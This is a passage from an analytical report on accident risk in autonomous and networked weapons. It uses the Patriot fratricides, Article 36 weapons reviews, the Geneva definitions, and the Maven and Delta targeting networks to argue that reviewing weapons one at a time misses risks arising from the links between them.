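Scharre and Hawley both call the shootdowns normal accidents. The Tornado shootdown is a doubtful case under Perrow's definition, which requires an interaction that nobody anticipated. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, and said this was no surprise after many training exercises. Hawley had also warned about relying on automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and an officer who investigated the shootdowns told him that he had predicted everything in it. Hawley replies that specialists can predict the kinds of error but not when or how often they will occur. That may be true, but an error of a predictable kind is closer to a component failure accident. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better candidate for a normal accident, because it required a false track, a misunderstood order and a passing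 jet together, and the standby rule that made the misunderstanding possible was itself a safety measure.

### Rare errors and many opportunities

Patriot's record in the war looks very bad or very good depending on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success.

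But the coalition also had about 60 Patriot batteries and flew about 41,000 sorties. If every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and two errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. This estimate is rough because no battery saw every flight, a battery could see the same aircraft many times, and the board says only that the possible observations were "in the millions". The 18 percent is the share of launches that hit friendly aircraft, while the much smaller figure estimates how often observing a friendly aircraft led to a launch.

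Even a very low error rate can produce accidents. Suppose that a type of weapon wrongly fires on one in every million friendly aircraft it observes, and that all the weapons of this type together make three million such observations in a war. On average, they would wrongly fire on three friendly aircraft.

Expected errors = 3,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*⁻³, or about 95 percent. If the observations are divided equally among 60 batteries, each battery makes 50,000, with an expected 0.05 errors, and has about a 95 percent chance of finishing the war without a mistake. The force could therefore shoot down three of its own aircraft even though nearly every crew made no mistakes.

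Scharre makes the same point with an error rate of one in 10,000, which a policymaker might accept as 99.99 percent safe. Over three million observations, that rate would produce about 300 errors.

A very low error rate is also hard to confirm by testing. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent trials without a single error. If one aircraft flew past every minute, day and night, the trials would take almost six years. A simulator could run them faster, but only for conditions that someone had thought to include.

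### A fleet of identical weapons

Weapons of the same type have the same software, so any flaw in it is present in all of them, and their errors are not independent. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the aggregate damage potential of all the weapons of one type that are operating at the same time. This makes the fleet a unit of analysis between the single weapon and the network. Weapons in a fleet can suffer a common-mode failure without exchanging any messages, because they share a design.

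Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one weapon fails each day, and the chance of all 100 failing together is negligible. If the weapons instead share a flaw that is triggered on 1 percent of days by a condition affecting all of them, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail on those days and none fail on the others. Tests of a single weapon would give the same failure rate in both cases.

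Eight American F-22 fighters shared a software flaw that appeared on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The testers knew about the date line but had not found its effect on the software. Copies with a shared flaw fail at the same time only if they all encounter the trigger, so an F-22 that stayed in Virginia would have kept its computers running.

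Scharre contrasts this with human error. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. He thinks this variety protects an army against mass fratricide, even if an autonomous weapon is less likely than a person to make any particular mistake.

The Patriot crews were less varied than this suggests. Hawley reports that the army taught them to trust the system without question and trained them with rote drills. He says this made the crews brittle in the same sense as the software, unable to handle unusual situations reliably. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 incident, operators in three places made the same mistake within seconds, and their agreement made them more confident. People with the same training and similar screens can evidently fail together too.

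The evidence is better for another of Scharre's arguments, that people can stop a weapon after its first mistake. Commanders changed how the Patriot batteries operated after the Tornado was lost. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, and Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version could have kept attacking friendly aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred. Human intervention doesn't always prevent another accident, and the commanders' first correction helped cause the second one, but people had ten days between the two accidents to intervene.

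Scharre's contrast leaves out one advantage of uniformity, which is that engineers can correct a software flaw in every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its crews and keep training their replacements. Hawley says that Patriot training has improved since 2003, but that similar incidents still occur in operational tests, especially when events depart from the script.

### What the narrow boundary does well

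A single weapon can be tested on a range. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying autonomous weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. Patriot's history gives this proposal some support. Batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and according to an army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), earlier exercises had shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified. These exercises included aircraft as well as batteries, so they tested slightly more than the weapon. Still, they revealed one of the main problems before the war, and the army failed to act on it.

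A single weapon also usually has an owner who can be made to fix it. The US Army could narrow Patriot's classification criteria without asking anyone else to change their equipment. The flight routes were harder to fix because separate organizations handled planning and operations, and the British inquiry could only recommend that they coordinate more closely. Ownership is also one reason governments buy weapons, and review their legality, one type at a time. But *MIL-STD-882E* lists hazard analysis for "systems-of-systems" as a separate task, so the Pentagon evidently does not expect analyzing each system on its own to find every hazard.

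The narrow boundary can also justify a low rating. Scharre thinks the risks of an extremely simple autonomous weapon may be manageable if people use it only in limited, controlled conditions. Many existing defensive weapons have another safeguard, because people on or near the ship or base being defended can watch the weapon and physically disable it. If such a weapon has a short range, a small magazine and few objects around it that resemble its targets, an analyst has good reasons to call it low-risk, and a wider boundary won't necessarily change that.

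But the rating applies only to the conditions the analyst assumed. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He considers that logic reasonable for Safeguard, because the computer had to handle the first salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot used it at lower altitudes, where the sky was more cluttered and identification was much harder. A low rating should therefore specify where the weapon may operate, what it may attack and how many may be active at once. If a commander wants to change any of these, an analyst should repeat the assessment.

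## Weapons reviews and definitions that examine one weapon at a time

Governments mostly check weapons one type at a time. The main legal check is the weapons review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires these reviews. Every review has a system boundary, even if nobody writes it down, because the reviewers have to decide what to examine.

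### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or other means of warfare. It covers states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, and it begins long before deployment. Reviewers have to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. They look first for treaties that ban it by name, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then apply more general rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, lists the general rules for these systems. It prohibits using any that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

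On the usual reading of Article 36, reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so a weapon can pass even though someone might misuse it. Almost any weapon would fail if reviewers had to consider every misuse. They can also approve a weapon with conditions, for example that soldiers never fire it near a town. Focusing on expected use is sensible for a legal test but poorly suited to assessing accident risk, because in an accident the weapon does something its users did not expect.

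Each state reviews its own weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers in its military services have reviewed weapons since 1974. Sweden uses a committee that also includes doctors and weapons engineers. No international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have generally identified fewer than twenty with a standing review procedure, though others may hold reviews privately or case by case. A weapon on the market may therefore not have passed a review anywhere.

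### What American definitions include

The US military's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, materials, services, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. By this definition, a Patriot battery's crew, generators and fuel trucks are all part of the weapon system. A working paper on autonomy by CNAS (2015) instead defines the system as whatever an engagement needs, such as the launching platform, sensor, targeting process and communications links, even if these are on several vehicles or aircraft.

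Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and the source of UNIDIR's definition of failure, defines a "weapon system" as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with nearly the same definition. In July 2026, Tan was still arguing that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update, though not an overhaul.

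The words "once activated" set a boundary in time. A missile has one obvious moment of activation, but a network that runs for months while weapons join and leave it does not, so it is hard to say which human decisions came before the network's activation and which count as intervention.

The directive deals with accidents more directly than Article 36. Its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it exempts from this approval some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against very fast or very large attacks. Patriot seems to fit this exemption, even though it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

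### The Geneva definition

The experts in Geneva have spent several years discussing how closely parts must be connected to count as one weapon system. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in November 2024 they provisionally agreed on an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The December 2025 draft changed this to a "functionally integrated combination". The text they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" and does not mention integration. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system.

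Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) why the change matters. The old wording, "functional integration", suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been outside the system, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", has no such requirement. The group's chair said that the two wordings meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because sensors, software and weapons can work together in a loose network where each part's role changes with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which parts make up the weapon system.

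The definitions give different answers for three things that might support a missile battery.

| Definition | Fuel truck | Weather station | Another unit's radar, useful but not essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military dictionary | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| CNAS | Outside | Outside | Inside only for engagements that depend on it |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
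| Geneva text, September 2026 | Outside | Perhaps inside | Inside |

For studying accidents, the radar is the most important of these, because it can send the battery a false track whether or not the battery needs the radar to work. The accidents Perrow describes often involve parts that did not need each other, like the cargo tank and engine room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. A definition based on what a weapon needs to work tends to leave out such connections. The September 2026 wording is therefore the most useful of the four for an accident analyst, though probably also the hardest for a reviewer to apply.

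The definition still leaves out some dangerous systems. It depends on what a system can do, so Patriot would qualify even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode, but a network with no automatic mode would not, however much its software had narrowed the choice of targets before a person approved the attack.

### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

The group of experts works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group could only make recommendations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, records the chair asking the parties to endorse the text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide how the work should continue. Austria complained at the same meeting that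 a few delegations had brought in major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December 2025 draft is therefore a guide to what the experts considered, but some of its clauses may not be in the adopted text.

The Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one country can block them.

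*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia. ABC News reports the same outcome but attributes the accusation against the two countries to activists.

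Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that states should choose their own forms of human control. So for at least two years, each government will probably keep deciding for itself where to draw the boundary of a weapon system.

### From lawful parts to an unsafe whole

There is a case that reviewing weapons separately says little about how safe they are together. It has four premises.

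1. A weapons review tests whether a weapon could be used lawfully.
2. Much of the accident risk in connected weapons comes from the links between them.
3. Those links change after the review.
4. No state reviews its opponent's weapons.

If all four are true, a government could approve every weapon it owns and still not know how likely they are to cause an accident together.

The premise about lawful use needs some qualification, because reviewers do consider reliability. A missile that went astray half the time would be indiscriminate, and a competent reviewer would reject it. But the law sets no acceptable failure rate, and a weapon accurate enough to be lawful can still cause accidents. A weapon with an error rate of one in a million is hardly indiscriminate, but a large force using it could still shoot down several of its own aircraft in a war.

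UNIDIR adds that accidents can happen in situations where international humanitarian law does not apply. If an autonomous gun shoots a border guard in peacetime, for example, there may be no armed conflict for the law to govern. Even in war, the law mainly protects civilians and fighters who are wounded or have surrendered, and it barely addresses soldiers whom their own side kills by mistake. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen, but this did not make Patriot an unlawful weapon. UNIDIR also argues that debates about who should answer for an attack are of limited help, because system accidents occur even where accountability is strong.

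The December 2025 draft comes closer to the concerns of normal accident theory. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. Interactive complexity makes effects hard to anticipate, so using a very complex weapon might break this rule. But the rule governs a commander's decision to use a weapon in particular circumstances, long after the review. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, participants in consultations on the draft also noted that it lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, which a safety engineer would ask about first.

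To illustrate the premise about links, suppose a radar reports 200 tracks a day, of which 2 percent are false. Its reviewers accept this because an officer checks every track and catches 95 percent of the false ones. A launcher's software treats every track it receives as confirmed, and its reviewers accept that because they assume an officer has checked the tracks. Later, the army connects the radar directly to the launcher.

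With the officer: 200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 false tracks a day

Without the officer: 200 × 0.02 = 4 false tracks a day

The launcher now receives twenty times as many false tracks, although the radar and the launcher both work as their reviewers expected. Each approval depended on an assumption about the other system, and neither review covered the link between them.

However, some of the risk is inside the individual weapon rather than in the links. A thorough review of the Patriot battery alone could have found its very broad criteria for recognizing missiles.

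Good evidence supports the claim that links change after approval. A notice on the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, places legal reviews in the procurement phase, before soldiers have had much chance to connect the weapon to anything else. The links in Sari's loose network could change during a single battle. Procedures also change. The standby rule that contributed to the second Patriot shootdown was at most ten days old, so a legal review would have had to take place within those ten days to catch it.

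The premise about opponents is the hardest to dispute. Article 36 applies to weapons that a state intends to have itself, and an opponent would have good reason not to hand over its software for inspection. UNIDIR's diagram of possible causes of failure includes inadvertent interactions, labelled "flash war", meaning fighting that automated systems start or escalate by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Two governments could each review their own weapons flawlessly without anyone examining how those weapons interact. Even allies can have this problem. The Tornado was British and the Patriot battery American, so a national review of either one would have treated the other as part of the surroundings.

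Approval of the parts is poor evidence that the whole is safe, but that does not mean the whole is unsafe. Connecting systems can also add checks, as the satellites and radars did in the 1980 false alarm.

### Reviewing the network as a means or method

Defenders of weapons reviews can answer that Article 36 is broader than this criticism assumes, because it covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. A method includes the way a force uses its weapons, and many lawyers would count targeting software as a means. On this reading, a state should review a program that recommends targets even if a person approves every attack, and should examine weapons together if it plans to use them together.

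The new Geneva wording could push states toward broader reviews. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that sensors and other equipment might require review because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon, though it is unclear whether the experts intended this. A broader review would probably have caught the bad connection between the radar and the launcher if the army had already planned that connection at the time.

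However, reviewers can't study every path through a flexible network as they would study a missile. Suppose a network has ten radars, four programs that process their data and six launchers, and any radar can reach any launcher through any program. There are 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 possible paths. If the programs can also combine data from two radars, the 45 possible pairs add another 1,080 paths. Reviewers could test a sample of the paths or set rules for which connections are allowed.

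Reviewers of the whole network would still judge whether its use would be lawful, so they could approve a network that is lawful but accident-prone. Reviewers who want to know about accident risk need to assess it separately.

### Repeating the review after changes

States can also review a weapon more than once. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS says they should check any modification that significantly changes an autonomous weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Directive 3000.09 calls for further testing when software changes could weaken important safety features. These later checks address the most obvious weakness of a single review at the time of purchase, which is that the weapon can change afterwards.

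Reviewing one weapon at a time works best when somebody modifies the weapon itself. In the example of the radar and the launcher, the army connects the two machines without modifying either. Under the September 2026 definition, the connected pair might count as a new combination and so require a new review, but someone would have to recognize it as one. The unit that lays the cable may not know what the reviewers assumed. A written list of those assumptions would help. It could state, for instance, that the launcher may receive only tracks that an officer has checked. Engineers could then compare each new connection with the list, which is much quicker than repeating the review.

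The word "significantly" creates another gap, because ten minor updates can add up to a major one without any of them requiring a review. Reviews can also be too slow. If a review takes three months and the network receives a software update every two weeks, about six updates arrive before the reviewers finish, so they approve a version that nobody uses. Armies could freeze the software during each review, but in wartime that might mean leaving a known fault unfixed or going without a defence against a new kind of jamming.

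### Hazard analysis for connected systems

Supporters of the present arrangements might reply that lawyers were never supposed to prevent accidents, because safety engineers have their own tools. The main American one is MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. It covers mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake and accidentally killing a guard in peacetime both count, whether or not anyone broke the law. The standard therefore avoids the limitation that UNIDIR identifies in humanitarian law.

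Its separate task for systems-of-systems covers interdependent systems connected to provide a capability. Analysts look for hazards that exist only because of the connections and write requirements to remove or reduce those hazards. They might find, for example, that a launcher treats unchecked tracks as confirmed, and require the radar to label each track so that the launcher rejects any that an officer has not approved. This task counts directly against the claim that nobody examines the links.

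Another part of the standard sorts software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. The highest category is for software that acts with no possibility of safe detection and intervention to prevent a mishap. The next is for software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. This is close to a rating for coupling, although the standard does not use Perrow's terms. A program's category could also change with the system boundary, because an officer or a separate computer elsewhere in the network might be the safeguard that the program lacks on its own.

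But the standard's tasks apply only if the government includes them in a contract. The company that builds the launcher may have no right to see the radar's design, and there may be no contract that covers the whole network. The government can solve this by appointing one organization to analyze all the connections, and should probably do so for any network that includes autonomous weapons. Analysts can list only the hazards they think of, so a careful analysis can make system accidents rarer but can't rule them out.

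The definition of a system-of-systems also excludes the enemy, because it covers only things that people connect for a common purpose. Two opposing forces have no such purpose, even if their weapons react to each other within seconds. Directive 3000.09 comes closer to including the enemy, because it requires tests against adversaries who adapt. In such a test, officers or a simulator play the enemy, using what the Pentagon knows about the enemy's weapons. This can show how an American weapon performs against decoys or jamming, but it is much less likely to show how an opponent's automated weapons would respond to the American one, particularly if the opponent has recently updated their software.

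## The sensor-to-shooter network as the unit of analysis

A system boundary drawn around one side's sensor-to-shooter network includes parts that a review of a single weapon leaves out, such as other units' sensors, the software that combines their reports, and the headquarters staff who act on those reports. The enemy is outside the boundary and counts as one of the conditions the network must handle.

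### Maven and Delta

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding and striking targets. It puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. After three weeks, strikes settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026).

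The Pentagon wants Maven to be a core part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan to connect the sensors and commanders of every service and of close allies. Congressional auditors found in April 2025 that the plan still had no guiding framework. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is expanding into supply and budgeting. An analyst who draws a boundary around Maven today may therefore have to redraw it next year.

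Ukraine's equivalent is Delta. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), traces it to volunteers who wanted to get drone sightings to the artillery faster. Delta had 50 users on the eve of Russia's 2022 invasion and has more than 200,000 today, according to *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* (Udinmwen, 2026). Troops used Delta to log over 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, about 6,600 a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine). A battalion chief of staff told the Times that the delay between reporting an enemy position and firing the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

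Most of these figures come from governments, soldiers or suppliers, and none gives a rate of mistaken attacks, so they are evidence of speed and scale but little evidence of accuracy. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in Iran. According to these sources, people still order the attacks in both networks, so neither network is an autonomous weapon, though either could direct one.

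### One target's path through the network

A target passes through roughly eight steps, though real networks may combine some of them or change their order.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Video, radar, intercepted signals | An object with a position |
| Merging | Reports that may concern the same object | One shared track |
| Identification | The track, and knowledge of who is where | A label such as enemy, friendly or uncertain |
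| Nomination | Labelled objects and the commander's priorities | A list of proposed targets |
| Pairing | A proposed target and the available weapons | A ranking of weapons |
| Approval | The target and the chosen weapon | An order or a refusal |
| Attack | The order and the latest position | A strike, often with video |
| Damage assessment | Video and reports of the strike | A record of what it hit |

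Maven's detection software draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone footage. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's prime minister said that Delta's software identifies 70 percent of unique pieces of enemy equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average. The other 30 percent go unidentified, and the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. An operator can check the object in a box, but nothing prompts anyone to look outside it. Camera images can also misdirect attention. *Military networks elicit errors*, an account of the philosopher Christine Boshuijzen's research from the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (2014), gives the example of a heat image that draws attention to a vehicle with its engine running, while a child playing nearby goes unnoticed.

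A second drone now films the truck, and a soldier reports hearing an engine. A person or program has to decide whether the three reports concern one vehicle. If the truck is wrongly merged with a rocket launcher that passed an hour earlier, its record will include the launcher's history, and every user will see only a single marker. Merging is also one of the network's main benefits. Méheut and Konovalova describe how Delta combined scattered sightings that meant little separately to reveal a hidden Russian artillery crew. But the same process could find a pattern in unrelated sightings.

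Delta's video display frames Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to identify in orange. The orange label is a useful safeguard if it is passed on to the target list. If the list allows only "enemy" or "friendly", the people who receive it can't know that an identification was uncertain.

Once nominated, the truck joins many other candidates. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 the head of the American agency that handles Maven's imagery said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. An entry on a list that long can look current even if it is based on an old sighting.

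Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, which suggests weapons for each target in the pairing step. Users can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. If the position of a friendly patrol is ten minutes out of date, the top-ranked weapon may endanger the patrol, and users won't be able to tell from the ranking that the position is old.

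An officer then approves the attack. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, says that Maven's operators can do this with a click and send the order directly to a weapon. If the approving officer is looking at the same merged track as the person who nominated it, the approval checks the decision but adds no new evidence about the truck. During the attack, the truck may move or passengers may climb out. Stopping the attack then depends on whether someone is watching and can still send the weapon a command.

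Damage assessment can then record the mistake as a success, because the video shows a burning vehicle and an operator logs it as a destroyed enemy launcher. Ukraine rewards units for confirmed drone strikes, which encourages good records but also gives crews a reason to interpret doubtful footage favourably. Ukraine also trains its detection software on battlefield video. If a mislabelled truck gets into the training data, the software may be more likely to mislabel the next one.

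At most of these steps, the people or programs downstream receive a result without all the evidence behind it. An error therefore often becomes harder to find as it moves from its source toward the weapon.

### How shared links create complexity

In a network of *n* parts, the number of possible pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows much faster than *n*. The number of possible groups of three grows even faster, which matters because system accidents involve several failures at once.

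| Parts | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 49 | 1,176 | 18,424 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

These numbers are upper limits, as are the roughly 20 billion pairs that Delta's 200,000 users could form. They are better evidence that nobody can check every combination than that the combinations are dangerous.

Engineers usually connect units through a shared hub instead of linking most of them directly, so 100 units need only 100 links. This makes the network easier to build, but a false track posted to the hub can still reach all 100 units. The units in each of the 4,950 pairs can therefore still affect each other indirectly, and a fault in the hub can now affect them all at once. Ukraine's defence minister said in 2025 that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, according to Janes. Relying on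 a single source should reduce errors from incompatible formats but make an outage or a corrupted database much more serious.

Other common-mode connections are less visible. *Complexity of Network Centric Warfare* (Alterman, 2004) points out that military networks depend on GPS for positions, and that most military communications also depend on it for timing. A jammer could therefore make a drone report the wrong position, a bomb miss and a radio lose synchronization, and operators might treat these as three separate faults.

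Common-mode failures are especially dangerous when people treat agreement between sources as confirmation. Suppose each of three sensors has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a truck for a launcher.

Three independent sensors all wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Three reports copied from one sensor all wrong: 0.1, or 10 percent

On the screen, both cases may look like three sources in agreement, although the second is 100 times more likely to be wrong.

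Most users also work from indirect information. Mukunda and Troy (2009), in *Caught in the Net*, compare reliance on military networks with banks' reliance on credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A rating simplified the risk of a loan, and bankers forgot how much it left out. A realistic icon on a commander's map also leaves out information, which its designers chose to omit years earlier. This is easier to forget with a realistic icon than with a miniature tank on a sand table, which is obviously a model. The argument is an analogy, but it fits Perrow's description of operators who have to infer what is happening from instruments.

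Training may not teach users much about how the system produces the icons they see. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for an eight-hour operator course, prompted by how quickly the Army is fielding Maven. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, but it seems far too little to learn how data from 179 sources can combine to produce a false track.

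Networks that exchange no data can still be linked by shared software. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, which it will adapt for its own forces without getting access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). A boundary based on data flow would separate the German and Ukrainian versions. But they may share flaws, at least until their developers have changed them substantially, so an analyst looking for common-mode failures should consider them together.

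### How automatic handoffs remove slack

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that before Maven, people were "literally moving detections left and right" between eight or nine systems. This was slow, and people could mistype a coordinate, but each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice something odd. If a false track passed through four people, each with an independent 30 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one of them would catch it would be about 76 percent.

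Chance that at least one catches it: 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, or 76 percent

If software replaces three of them, the remaining person has to spot 76 percent of errors instead of 30 percent to keep the network equally safe. That may be possible if the software gives this person better evidence and enough time to study it.

Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, the program that produced the system, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. On a 100-minute task, that left three minutes for analysis. If software cut the collecting to two minutes, analysts could spend six minutes on analysis and still finish in eight. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That outcome depends on whether commanders use the time saved for more checking or more strikes.

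Coupling depends on how long an error takes to reach a weapon. The published figures don't establish how tightly coupled the network is, partly because the number of strikes a day measures only its output. Delta's 6,600 strikes a day amount to one every 13 seconds, but many crews work at the same time, and each may have several minutes for its own target.

Output still matters if it overwhelms the people checking it. If 20 people did nothing but judge 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or almost 29 minutes if the 1,000 were spread over 24 hours. Maven's maximum rate is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people check in practice, though it shows how little time they would have if commanders used the system at full speed.

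The drop from 20 minutes to five on the Ukrainian front is better evidence of tighter coupling. If headquarters needed ten minutes to discover a wrong identification, it could cancel the attack under the old procedure, but under the new one the shells would already have landed. The Ukrainians had good reason to accept this risk, because targets often vanished before the old chain of radio calls was complete.

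Networks can also remove slack in people and equipment. Mukunda and Troy explain that a network allows units to specialize, because each can call on others for whatever it lacks. Specialists do more with the same resources but have less in reserve when something unexpected happens. Alterman, who broadly supports networking, similarly compares networked forces to factories that keep almost no stock, and urges the Pentagon to set aside reserves.

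### Perrow on network-centric warfare

Perrow applied his own theory to military networks in *Difficulties with Network Centric Warfare* (Perrow, 2004). It replies to Alterman's paper and discusses the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces through shared data. Perrow counted seven new or reorganized units, 21 programs and 19 "assets", such as aircraft and sensors, in Alterman's description. He called this a clear case of interactive complexity and said that a "fog of systems" could replace the fog of war. He was more careful about coupling, saying only that such a system would crash if it was also tightly coupled.

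Much of the chapter is about how organizations build networks. If each service develops its own system, the services can experiment, but their systems can't communicate. If the Pentagon imposes one system on everyone, that system becomes hard to change and gives the enemy a single large target. Connecting the separate systems afterwards makes each less useful locally and creates more ways for their errors to interact. Perrow saw no neat solution, but thought networks worked best when they started small, grew by trial and error and their builders didn't promise much.

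He also worried that generals would use the network to micromanage. In a traditional army, each level summarizes information before passing it up, which protects senior officers from overload and junior ones from interference. Perrow thought the skill was deciding what to leave out, whereas writers on networked warfare seemed to assume that everyone should receive everything.

He offered the Internet, power grids, clusters of small firms and terrorist networks as alternatives, all of which could grow without adding layers of management because their local units were largely autonomous. The power grid was a poor example. Local autonomy evidently doesn't guarantee loose coupling, since a cascade of grid failures in August 2003 blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario.

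The chapter's evidence about combat is thin. Perrow describes a 1999 exercise in California in which one team had handheld screens showing the enemy's positions, found them too complicated to use, and lost to a team with cheap walkie-talkies. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using Delta decimated NATO formations in simulations. The newer result is more relevant to current technology, but both exercises tested which side would win, and a network can help a side win battles while causing more accidents.

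Perrow's organizational predictions have held up better. He doubted that the Pentagon would achieve its vision within a couple of decades, and in May 2026 the US Army secretary told the Senate that Ukraine's Delta connected every drone, sensor and weapon in one network while the American system did not. Delta began small and outside the official hierarchy, much as Perrow recommended. Ukraine has since made it standard across its military, so his warning about a single large target now applies to Delta too.

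### The Dutch task force in Uruzgan

A reconnaissance drone unit in Task Force Uruzgan, which the Netherlands sent to Afghanistan from 2006 to 2010, shows how hidden links can cause trouble even without much automation. Kramer (2016), who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, uses the case in *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of "organizational choice" into the principle of "infinite freedom"?* to criticize the idea that connected units will coordinate themselves.

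The drone unit belonged to the artillery and had trained in airspace closed to other aircraft. In Uruzgan it had to share airspace, and soon after one launch a drone nearly hit an Apache helicopter. The control tower ordered drones to take off at exact times, without knowing that their engines had to warm up first. It also expected the drones to see and avoid other aircraft, although their cameras pointed at the ground. Intelligence officers asked the unit to look for a red car, but the cameras were black and white. The unit's radios could not reach some of the units whose operations affected its own. Because personnel rotated often, the unit had to keep explaining what its drones could do.

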